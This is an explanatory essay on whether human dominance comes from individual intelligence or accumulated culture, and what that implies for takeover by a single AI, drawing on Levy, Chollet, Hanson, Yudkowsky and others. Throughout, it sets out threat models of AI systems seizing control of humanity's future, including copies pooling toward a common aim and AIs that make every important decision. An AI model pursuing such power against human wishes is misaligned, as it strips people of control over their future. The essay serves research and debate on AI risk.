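# Culture, Intelligence and Single-AI Takeover: The Cultural-Evolution Objection and Its Reply

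## What is in dispute and the terms it needs

The cultural-evolution objection is a criticism of a well-known argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that humans dominate other animals because humans are smarter, so a machine smarter than humans could come to dominate humans. Critics answer that people owe their power to knowledge, tools and institutions that many people built up over many generations, and that no single clever system could outcompete all of that. Defenders reply that no other animal has built up anything comparable. They think the ability to build culture is a feature of human minds, and that a better mind would probably have more of it.

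The disagreement is partly about why humans, and no other ape, came to dominate the planet, and partly about machines, so the evidence comes from primatology, archaeology and psychology as well as AI research. The dispute also matters for policy. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that people who expect a single, vastly intelligent machine will write policies to prevent a technology that may never exist. If they are wrong, dropping those policies would be a serious mistake.

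### The argument from chimpanzees

The comparison goes by several names. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem; Richard Ngo, who writes on AI risk, calls it the second species argument. A typical version appears in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023): humans are physically weaker than many animals, became the dominant species through their cognitive abilities, and now decide whether tigers and gorillas survive, so AIs much more intelligent than people might disempower people in the same way. Laid out in premises:

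1. Humans control the fate of the other apes.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than the other apes.
3. An AI system could exceed humans in intelligence as humans exceed the other apes.
4. Therefore, an AI system could come to control the fate of humans.

Few people dispute premise 1. The usual support for premise 3 is a comparison of hardware. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and uses neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock runs roughly ten million times faster. These figures suggest that machines could surpass the human brain, but clock speed doesn't measure speed of thought, so the figures don't establish how much of that potential engineers can use.

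The conclusion also requires that whatever gave humans control would give control to a system that had more of it. Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" for roughly this reason. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, gives a second example of lions and leopards, which live alongside chimpanzees and fairly often kill them, though they are presumably less intelligent. So more intelligent species don't generally control less intelligent ones. Only humans do, and the question is what sets them apart.

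According to the cultural-evolution objection, humans control the other apes because they inherit knowledge, tools and institutions that many people improved over many generations, and a human without that inheritance is not much more formidable than an ape. An AI that was only a better individual mind would therefore not have the power over humanity that humans have over chimpanzees, since it would have to outdo the whole inheritance and everyone now adding to it.

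Defenders of the argument reply that chimpanzees also live in groups but never built up a cultural inheritance like the human one, so the capacity to build one must be a feature of human minds. They argue that a superhuman mind would have more of this capacity, and could learn what humans have already accumulated and extend it faster than people can.

The objection targets premise 2. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), for example, the philosopher Levy grants that human success required intelligence but denies that intelligence was enough. If premise 2 is false, the conclusion does not follow even if premise 3 is true. The reply, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made in several forms, does not dispute the history. It rejects the objection's assumption that culture and intelligence are rival explanations. If "intelligence" includes whatever lets humans have culture, premise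 2 survives the objection.

A defender who widens "intelligence" in premise 2 to include the capacity for culture must also widen it in premise 3. Beyond pointing to a fast processor, the defender must then show that an AI could exceed humans in that capacity by something like the margin that separates humans from chimpanzees.

Carlsmith also raises a difference unrelated to culture. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many aspects of the AI systems they build. Both sides can accept this difference, which bears more on what a powerful AI would want and what people would allow it to do than on where human power came from.

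### Culture and what it builds

In this debate, "culture" means information that individuals acquire from others and that affects their behaviour, including skills, tools, norms and institutions. The early anthropologist Edward Tylor defined culture as something "acquired by man as a member of society". Biologists later adapted the definition to cover any behaviour or knowledge that passes between individuals through social learning, as *Animal cultures* recounts. Tylor's wording excludes chimpanzees by definition, but whether they have culture should be decided by observing them.

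Social learning is learning from or through others, while individual learning is finding things out for oneself. An ape learns individually if it bashes at a nut until it discovers how to open it, and socially if it picks up the trick by watching its mother. The definition in *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* also covers learning from the products of others, which includes a student with a textbook and, on a natural reading, a language model that trains on text people wrote. In practice the two mix, as when a learner gets a hint from someone else and then works out the rest by trial and error. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* makes this point about human learning in general.

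Many animals have culture in this sense. Fewer have cumulative culture, which successive generations improve until it exceeds what one individual could invent alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) lists four requirements for the process: an individual changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that improvements build on one another. Meerkats do not meet the last requirement. Pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced, but no meerkat then found a better way to eat them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the full process to a ratchet, which turns forwards and does not slip back. How well a population keeps its improvements depends on transmission fidelity, the share of a body of knowledge that survives the passage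 from one generation of learners to the next.

Even modest improvements can meet those four requirements. A path that each generation of walkers shortens a little would qualify, though one determined walker might have found the shortest path alone. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed a stricter criterion, that the result must exceed what any individual could invent. Mesoudi and Thornton warn that researchers slip between weaker and stronger definitions and then seem to contradict one another. The argument about AI depends on the stricter criterion, because the critics claim that a lone mind could not produce such results.

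A smartphone, the everyday example, needs purified silicon, a battery, a radio, strong thin glass and a good deal of mathematics, and each of those depends on older trades, down to mining and smelting. No engineer could make one from raw materials, let alone invent all its parts without having heard of any of them. *It's not who you know*, a study of how children innovate and imitate, lists smartphones alongside stone tools and medical technologies as products of the same process, in which innovation supplies new ideas and social learning saves the next person from rediscovering them.

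Making a phone takes a factory as well as information. The wider term "accumulated capital" covers a society's stock of knowledge, equipment, organizations and institutions. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival, observes that whoever owns a factory can use the intellectual work of the people who built it, even if nobody wrote that work down and the owner could not explain it. An AI that had read the entire internet would have much of humanity's knowledge but would not have its factories.

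A takeover occurs when an AI system gains control over humanity's future against human wishes. Grace distinguishes rapidly destroying humanity from slowly accruing power and resources, and either would count as a takeover. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a takeoff is local if one project pulls away from all the others. A local takeoff would make takeover by one system much easier to imagine, which is why the economist Robin Hanson's doubts about AI takeover began with doubts that any one project could outgrow the economy around it. But many competing projects could share a takeoff without any of them seizing control, and a patient system might take over even after a takeoff that was not local.

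### Three things called intelligence

Much of the trouble comes from the word "intelligence", which may refer to any of three things. The first is individual intelligence, one mind's ability to solve new problems, as distinct from the knowledge and tools it has been given. The second is the capacity for culture, which is whatever abilities allow a creature to acquire, keep, improve and pass on cumulative culture. The third is what a whole civilization can do.

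Writers rarely say which sense of "intelligence" they mean, and sometimes they mean two at once. Carlsmith uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, deducing and remembering, which a person can do alone, as well as communicating, explaining and cooperating, which require other people. This is a reasonable description of human minds, but it makes part of the capacity for culture a component of intelligence. A critic and a defender could therefore both accept it and still disagree about which of these abilities explain human success.

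Evans and colleagues hold that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, holding that superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies and corporations, according to Columbia's Data Science Institute in *Why Glen Weyl says superintelligence is already here and its social*. Someone who uses "intelligence" this way is hardly discussing the same subject as someone who uses it for a score on a reasoning test. The goal of AI research is ambiguous in the same way. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) asks whether the aim is to rival isolated individuals or the collective intelligence of entire societies, and notes that most AI benchmarks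 test agents working alone.

The following argument uses "intelligence" in two senses: human intelligence produced the atomic bomb, this AI is somewhat more intelligent than a human, so this AI could produce an even better weapon. In the first premise, "human intelligence" means what a society did. By Grace's account, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as clever as John von Neumann working on it. In the second premise, "intelligent" describes one mind. So even if both premises are true, the conclusion is, in Grace's phrase, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

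Not every task works like building the bomb, and Grace gives mathematics as an exception. Suppose several people can solve level 9 problems and nobody can solve a level 10. An AI that solves a level 10 is only slightly better than the best human mathematician, but it has surpassed all of human society, because on that measure society is no better than its best member. How far the slide misleads depends on how much of a given kind of power resembles proving a hard theorem and how much resembles completing a large construction project.

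Critics can overgeneralize too. The fact that every great human achievement was collective doesn't show that every possible mind would need a collective to do the same thing. Similarly, the scribe's ignorance of economics doesn't show what other kinds of mind could work out alone.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains would make the dispute pointless. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Premise 2 would also mean little more than that humans are powerful because they are good at getting what they want, which nobody denies and which explains nothing. Carlsmith avoids this problem by stating explicitly that he does not mean "achieving objectives".

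### One program or a million copies

"A single AI" is almost as ambiguous. It may mean one running program that does one thing at a time, or an AI agent together with all its copies, perhaps millions of them, insofar as they act on a common aim. People cannot copy themselves, so we have never needed to distinguish these in ordinary language. But software is easy to copy, and Evans and colleagues describe agents that already split in two, start new copies of themselves, hand out subtasks and recombine the results.

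Yudkowsky prefers the wider meaning. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he writes that it matters little whether a system is "a hundred agents or a single agency" as long as its behavior looks coherent from outside.

The objection is strongest against a single running program. By the Manhattan Project arithmetic, one program somewhat better than a person would lose. Against a hundred thousand copies, each as able as one member of the project's staff, the arithmetic no longer supports the objection, at least on labour. Grace concedes that her reasoning does not rule out great progress by a set of AI systems that together are more capable than a large number of people. The copies would still lack the rest of the accumulated capital, meaning the plants, the uranium and the authority to use them, and would have to buy, borrow,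 build or steal it.

Under the wider meaning, some of the disagreement seems to be about words. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" and contrasts this with a single AI outthinking the world. A reader who answered his essay imagines thousands of near-identical copies pursuing shared goals. If the automated firm consists of such copies, and they share the same goals, Patel and the reader may be describing the same thing. Evans and colleagues oppose the idea of a single titanic mind, but they describe an agent that creates an internal society to work on a hard problem and dissolves it when the problem is solved. Yudkowsky could call that a single agency without changing the description.

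Whether copies count as a single AI then depends on whether they share a "common aim". Copies that start out identical may receive different instructions, work for different owners and accumulate different experience. A million copies working for rival owners toward rival ends count as a million AIs in this argument, and each must contend with the other 999,999 as well as the human economy.

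## The objection: human power comes from accumulated culture

The scientific side of the objection starts with survival. A clever newcomer with nobody to ask will probably die on an Arctic coast where local families raise children. *The cultural niche* (2011), by Boyd, Richerson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, extends this point to every habitat. They argue that humans may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is nearly smart enough to gather all the information needed to survive in even one place.

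Cultural evolutionists oppose the view that inventions come from good brains. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, quote with disapproval the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that things get invented because "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Cultural evolutionists think inventions come mostly from small improvements. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions first. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, fairly weak intelligence can produce things that no genius could invent if a whole population applies it to inventing and selecting ideas, generation after generation.

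Henrich and Muthukrishna call a network of people who learn from one another a "collective brain" and argue that its rate of innovation depends on its size, its connections, its means of passing on knowledge and the variety of minds in it. A larger population has more ideas and is less likely to lose a rare skill when the few people who have it die. More connection usually helps, but too much can lead everyone to settle too soon on the same mediocre solution. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and then almost vanished for a century after Ford's Model T beat it on price and range.

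Some of their evidence comes from American patents between 1880 and 1940. Winkler and colleagues found that more populous counties produced more patents per person, especially where the population was more varied, as measured by surnames. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more varied counties. Because inventive people may have moved to such places, the researchers also looked at immigration that famines and new railway lines had steered towards particular counties. If the pattern is causal, a person's inventiveness depends partly on the people around them.

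### How fast humans spread

In March 2026 the anthropologist Charles Perreault estimated culture's effect on human expansion by asking how long a typical mammal lineage would need to spread as widely as humans have (Perreault 2026, *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*). According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026), he collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to its age, its number of species and its spread of body sizes, which are three signs of how much evolution the group has been through. From those relationships he could estimate how much evolution a group would normally need to cover as much land as humans do, about 51 million square miles.

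The answer was roughly 88 million years. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports that it also took some 2,200 separate species. Humans took about 300,000 years and remained one species. Finally, Perreault compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human cultural groups, and concluded that humans are generalists as a species but specialists as groups. Kalahari hunter-gatherers, for example, might not survive long in Greenland, nor Inuit hunters in the Kalahari.

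The figure of 88 million years is probably rough. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* examined 26,345 lineages and found that older species have larger ranges, but the effect was weak (a standardized effect of 0.16). Perreault worked with larger groups and used two measures besides age, so this is only a partial check on his method. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 88 million years and, say, 40 million. Either figure would make humans more than a hundred times faster than the typical mammal.

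The comparison doesn't show what made humans faster, because other mammals lack human language, cooperation and brains as well as human culture. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution and was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success but that the cause could turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture. The estimate is much better evidence against slow genetic adaptation than for any one of these causes. All eight billion people together are less genetically diverse than single populations of chimpanzees, so the Inuit's adaptation to the Arctic was mostly not genetic.

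An earlier study, Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), supports the general claim about speed. It compared rates of change in human technologies and animal bodies. Change looks faster when measured over a short interval, which exaggerates the speed of cultural change because measurements from recent periods often cover shorter intervals. After correcting for this effect, Perreault still found that culture evolves faster than bodies do.

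### Levy and the Martian model

Levy applies this science to AI. He accepts that machines much more intelligent than people will probably exist this century. People often call this event "the singularity", but they use the same name for a second event, in which our fate comes to depend on machines as the fate of gorillas depends on us. Levy distinguishes the two, and thinks we expect the second to follow from the first because we have a mistaken picture of our own success. He calls this picture the Martian model, after the film in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by reasoning his way through one problem after another.

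His main evidence against the model is the amount of technology that life in the Arctic requires. The central Inuit wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, under two kinds of boots. They built snow houses that stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, with walls kept near freezing so that they did not melt. Levy argues that no one person could invent all of this, or perhaps even learn it all. He points to well-equipped European explorers who died in places where local people lived well.

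He also cites experiments on imitation. In one from 1993, an experimenter used a rake with its tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who had watched this turned the rake over and used the flat side, while children tended to copy the inefficient method. Levy infers that our ancestors did better by picking up the local way of doing things than by working out a new one. That seems a fair inference about creatures surrounded by adults who usually knew better, but the experiments are weaker evidence about how a far better reasoner would do.

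Levy uses "intelligence" to mean individual intelligence, and he rates human intelligence as "not very much more impressive" than that of gorillas or baboons. He credits human success to our capacity for culture, so a machine could match or exceed our intelligence and still lack what made us powerful.

But Levy recognizes that a machine might not need what made humans powerful, just as humans outcompete birds without being able to fly. So he considers two ways a machine might win by intelligence alone.

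Engineers might build a machine without human weaknesses, such as the tendency to look for evidence in favour of what we already believe. Levy has two answers. First, some shortcuts are unavoidable for any mind. Even a simple choice, such as where to eat dinner, involves endless considerations, so a faster processor still needs a rule for when to stop. Second, other weaknesses may be useful in groups. People find faults in other people's theories more easily than in their own, so a community of biased people can test ideas well, and a machine without the bias might contribute less to it. These answers show that a machine would have limitations, but not that they would be as severe as ours, and Levy grants that better design could remove some of them.

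The other possibility depends on the rate of environmental change. Copying others is useful when the environment changes at a moderate pace. If it hardly changes, genes can encode the solutions, and if it changes very fast, old solutions are useless. Levy thinks the internet and mass media help human culture keep up with rapid change. He worries more about AIs that somehow stop the world from changing after taking in everything people have written. They would then have the same culture as us, with no new culture to come, so their greater intelligence would be decisive. He considers this very unlikely, partly because AI is speeding up change and partly because AIs would already need enormous power to stop it, when stopping it was supposed to give them that power.

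He was writing before large language models, and he mainly had in mind a machine that relies on processing power without culture. Developers now train their systems on a large part of what humanity has written down. Two of his points still apply. Some know-how may exist only in trained bodies and so can't be learned by reading, and any fixed stock of culture goes out of date. But a system that keeps reading can stay current, and he describes such AIs in an endnote.

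Levy sees no reason in principle why AIs couldn't develop their own cumulative culture. AIs might adjust the biases that lead a population to adopt one innovation and ignore another, or quickly test many cultural variants in simulation. Their culture could then improve faster than ours, and they could surpass us.

He is optimistic at this point because he thinks groups think better when their members disagree. AIs would therefore gain from people who see things differently, and might find it more efficient to keep real human cultures going than to imitate them. They would want people who were flourishing and still engaged in inquiry, since people kept as pampered pets would have little to contribute. Innovations also tend to spread, even between enemies, so humans could pick up much of what the AIs discovered.

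Even if this argument is right, it gives us more reason to expect that AIs would look after people than that people would stay in control. AIs that made every important decision and looked after humans as a source of useful dissent would still have taken over in the sense used here. They would also have to value that dissent more than the land and energy that billions of people use. Levy does not claim to have offered "anything like a decisive argument". He says that superintelligence might not need culture, that AI culture might do us more harm than good, or that AIs might simulate the diversity they want. He claims only that the Martian model is false, and that people who fear superintelligence because they find the model intuitive should hesitate.

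### Chollet: intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AIs design successively better AIs until machines far surpass humans. Levy treats intelligence as something in the head and denies that it explains our success, whereas Chollet denies that it is mainly in the head. In passages quoted in Crivello's critical response, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", and that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to a discovery than one transistor matters to a chip.

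Harvard University's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports that Weyl illustrated intelligence in this sense with kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory line workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process. They became better at improving their own step, although none of them could have learned everything that goes into a car. If the factory is intelligent, its intelligence lies partly in how information is distributed among the workers.

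Chollet argues that circumstances, not brains, now limit what people can achieve. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. The same brain could do far more today, so the environment must have been holding it back. He also cites feral children, who he says never develop human intelligence. By the same reasoning, a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably do no better than a smart person.

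To support this, Chollet points out that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its outstanding problems. In a reply to the essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that such people are only slightly unusual. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so differences among them can't reveal much about a mind built very differently. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Chollet's comparison, but it isn't evidence of what a very different mind could do.

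Chollet's most direct argument against an intelligence explosion is that none of the billions of humans who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He says civilization may manage it, but the resulting AI will be no more able than we are to do it alone. Crivello answers that such an AI need not work alone, since its owners could run a million copies. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of Go, a board game that people had studied for centuries. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. That disproves any general rule that one system cannot outdo what a civilization has accumulated. But a computer can simulate millions of games of Go and immediately determine who has won, which it cannot do for drug trials or most other human activities.

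Crivello also thinks Chollet undervalues individuals. Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, and Newton developed calculus at his parents' place in the countryside while avoiding a plague, although better-placed people had the same earlier work to build on. Henrich and Muthukrishna list both calculus and the relativity of time among the discoveries that more than one person made independently, and the world would still have got calculus without Newton. But very few of the people with access to the same books discovered it, so ability must have influenced who did, and possibly how soon.

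Chollet also claims that civilization improves itself only at a linear pace, which is the weakest part of his essay. Crivello and Yudkowsky both object that world economic output has grown exponentially. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky agrees that science has not sped up recently, and blames human bureaucracies. The cultural-evolution objection doesn't depend on Chollet's claim about linear progress, since human power could come from culture whether culture grew linearly or exponentially.

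### The argument from constancy

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence from "techne". Intelligence is an individual's cognitive capacity, while techne is a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technology. A surgeon with a modern operating theatre has far more techne than an equally intelligent surgeon in ancient Rome. They observe that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably.

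They also argue that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake humans in techne gradually. A machine would pass the least equipped people long before it passed the best equipped, which would give human organizations time to keep control. However, the time this takes depends on how fast the machine improves as well as on how widely human techne varies. Much of that variation exists because people take years to learn things and can't all afford the equipment. Software that can copy a skill from another program would avoid the years of learning, but it would still have to obtain the equipment.

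Their observation about history is one version of an argument from constancy, which Levy also gives in an endnote:

1. Human brains have changed little over a long period.
2. Human power grew enormously in that period.
3. Something that stayed the same cannot explain the growth.
4. Therefore, something other than better brains explains it, and accumulated culture is the obvious candidate.

The first premise is much safer over short periods than over long ones. Levy looks back about 50,000 years, to when people began to behave in recognizably modern ways, and says only that intelligence has "probably" not risen nearly as much as our mastery of problems. Some researchers have proposed that a mutation around that time made people more creative. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* objects that Neanderthals, a separate species, seem to show a similar cultural acceleration at about the same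 time. It suggests instead that an unstable climate favoured cultural animals and that growing populations then produced more innovations. The industrial era, by contrast, has lasted only about ten generations, which is very little time for human brains to have evolved.

IQ scores did rise during the twentieth century, but Levy replies that cultural change very likely caused the rise, which would make it further evidence of what culture can do. Henrich and Muthukrishna similarly count number systems and fractions as culturally inherited tools that make individuals better at solving problems.

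So the argument does show that intelligence is not sufficient for power. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, metal or cities. Anyone who thinks a human-level mind quickly becomes powerful in any setting has to explain why humans took so long.

It does not establish that more intelligence would add little. Suppose that a society's knowledge, K, grows in proportion to both K and the intelligence, I, of the people who use it, so that dK/dt = aIK, where a is a constant. If I never changes, every difference between one century and the next comes from accumulated knowledge, as the critics say. But in the time this society takes to multiply its knowledge by ten, a society with twice the intelligence and the same starting point multiplies its knowledge by a hundred. Suppose instead that intelligence above some minimum has no effect on growth. The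 first society's history would look the same. Data from a period in which brains hardly changed are therefore consistent with both possibilities.

Evidence from before that period doesn't separate the effects of brains and culture any better. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that our ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, mainly for learning from others and teaching them. Brains and culture were growing together during that time, so the argument from constancy doesn't apply.

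A critic can still argue that more intelligence would add little because the bottleneck on progress is experiments, not thinking. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument, separating knowledge from intelligence and deriving a limit on how much intelligence can speed up progress. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that progress might be only fifty times faster, which would still be a large speedup.

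The gain from faster thinking depends on how much of a field's time goes to thinking rather than experiments. If thinking takes up 98 per cent of the time and experiments take the rest, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole process about fifty times faster. If thinking takes up half the time, faster thinking can at most double the pace. A better mind might also choose better experiments and need fewer of them, which would raise the limit.

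## The economic version: one project against the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson's objection would hold even if humans came to dominate the other apes through brainpower alone. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human tools, buy them or hire humans to make more, but a company whose rival has a better AI can try all three. Hanson therefore asks how far one competitor can pull ahead while the others learn from it and trade with it.

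Hanson argued the point with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for one AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, but Hanson disagreed.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to make other tools, sometimes in a loop where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. A tight loop can set off a burst of improvement, but most bursts soon end. Hanson counts at most three in all of history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's managers believe they have found another. They plan to keep their main improvements to themselves, use each improved tool to improve the rest, and emerge only when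 their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up their own improvement. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools don't seem to have made it exceptionally productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubts that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped much. He says most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually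 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". The mouse didn't change Engelbart's brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether even a very good designer can do without the small insights. Engelbart is also only one case, and because his team ran out of money, it is weak evidence about what a richer team could do.

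### Why leads tend to shrink

Hanson argues that a lone team lacks "content", the many separate facts, skills, methods and habits that a mind or a society has picked up. He contrasts content with architecture, the basic design of the mind that holds it. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined giving some humans a better mental architecture and leaving "a pile of them off in the forest somewhere". He expected the rest of us to outcompete them because we would have a far larger base to work from. He also thinks the scope of insights probably follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones. A project that hopes to win by insight alone is therefore relying on finding several of the rare broad ones before anyone else.

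A project that makes important advances also has to keep them from its competitors. Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round helps a competitor win the next. It tends to be narrow if competitors buy inputs from one another, since part of a winner's gains then goes to its suppliers. Leaks also narrow the gap, especially between competitors who use the same standards and can understand the leaked information.

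Hanson then applies the list to history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all traces of other forms on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. He takes this as a good sign for the next big innovation.

History is less comforting for people who were slow to adopt farming or industry. Hanson says farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. No single village of farmers conquered the world, but hunters still lost most of the land. If AI follows that pattern, many projects might share the gains while people with no stake in any of them lose out. In Hanson's picture, AIs, their owners and the wider economy all improve rapidly together. His argument counts against takeover by one system, but it doesn't show that humans would stay in charge of an economy full of AIs.

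Levy denies that intelligence explains human control over the other apes. Hanson could accept that it does, and that an AI could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass the other apes, and still doubt that one AI would be alone at that level. He thinks that by the time one project has such a system, others will have something close to it.

Yudkowsky accepted the conditions on Hanson's list and added more, mainly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson saw no reason to expect AIs to have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

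They also disagreed about whether we can learn anything about AI from the earlier transitions. Yudkowsky complained that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading assumes most of the conclusion. Hanson answered that his concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades. That is a good reason to prefer them to concepts invented for the occasion. But those researchers studied economies run by people, and a handful of past transitions is a very small sample.

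### How their predictions turned out

While arguing about foom, Yudkowsky and Hanson also made smaller predictions, several of which can now be checked. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand so that a program could reason from them. Hanson was impressed by its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky said it knew nothing about the real world. Today's language models don't need it. Yudkowsky also expected ordinary AI to arrive before brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first, but they still look distant. Both men had stressed how uncertain they were about timing, so this point counts for less.

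Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about whether AI projects could share improvements. In 2008 every research group had its own design, and Yudkowsky thought that what one AI learned would be very hard to pass to another. He said that even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts in what amounted to different languages. Any improvements would then stay with the AI that made them, which would favour a local takeoff. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge. AI did converge, and nearly all the leading systems are now neural networks. Most use a design called the transformer, so a better method for text often helps with speech and images as well.

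Methods have leaked more freely than the contents of trained models. Researchers can sometimes combine what two models have learned by averaging the numbers inside them, but this usually works only if both began as copies of the same model. With unrelated models, engineers more often train one on the other's output. Yudkowsky's remark about different languages therefore had some basis, but the obstacle turned out to be much smaller than he expected.

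Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that, with the right algorithms, a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That fairly describes the 2012 breakthrough, when graphics chips let researchers run a much larger image-recognition network, AlexNet, than they otherwise could have. Huge increases in computing power drove much of the progress that followed. Better algorithms also mattered, more than Hanson's remark suggests, but nobody has come close to running a human-level mind on an old desktop.

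Neither man has clearly won the argument about content. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without human games, as evidence that an AI could discard the knowledge people had accumulated. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. Google DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, was first trained on human games. Language models, which are much more general than any game-playing program, learn from a large share of what people have written.

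That supports Hanson's belief that a general AI would need human content, but it supports his conclusion less. The improved humans in his forest lost because they had no access to everyone else's knowledge, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of it. The model still lacks the unwritten know-how and the equipment.

They also disagreed about how many insights were still missing. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, possibly only one or two, while Hanson expected progress to come from a great many small ones. The transformer fits Yudkowsky's view because it is a fairly simple idea with enormous consequences. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as improving on its predecessor in a hundred little ways, which is closer to what Hanson expected. The number depends on what one counts as an insight.

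Overall, Hanson comes out slightly ahead on these predictions, but they were few and secondary to the main question of whether one project would suddenly leave the others behind. As of late 2026, none has. Several companies have models of similar ability, and the lead changes often. Hanson would expect this, but Yudkowsky gave no date for the jump, and a close race beforehand doesn't rule it out. A lead of a few months is short by the standards of industrial history, but it could be decisive if a takeoff lasted weeks.

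### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made a newer version of the economic objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject "fast takeoff" and compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but, like earlier technologies, to do so gradually and through the choices of the people and institutions that use it.

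Hanson's argument concerns leaks between competitors, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on the delay between an invention and its effects. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, divides this delay into four stages. First, a model gains a capability, such as writing code. Next, someone turns it into a product. Early users then learn to work with the product. Finally, organizations, training and laws adapt, which Narayanan thinks takes decades.

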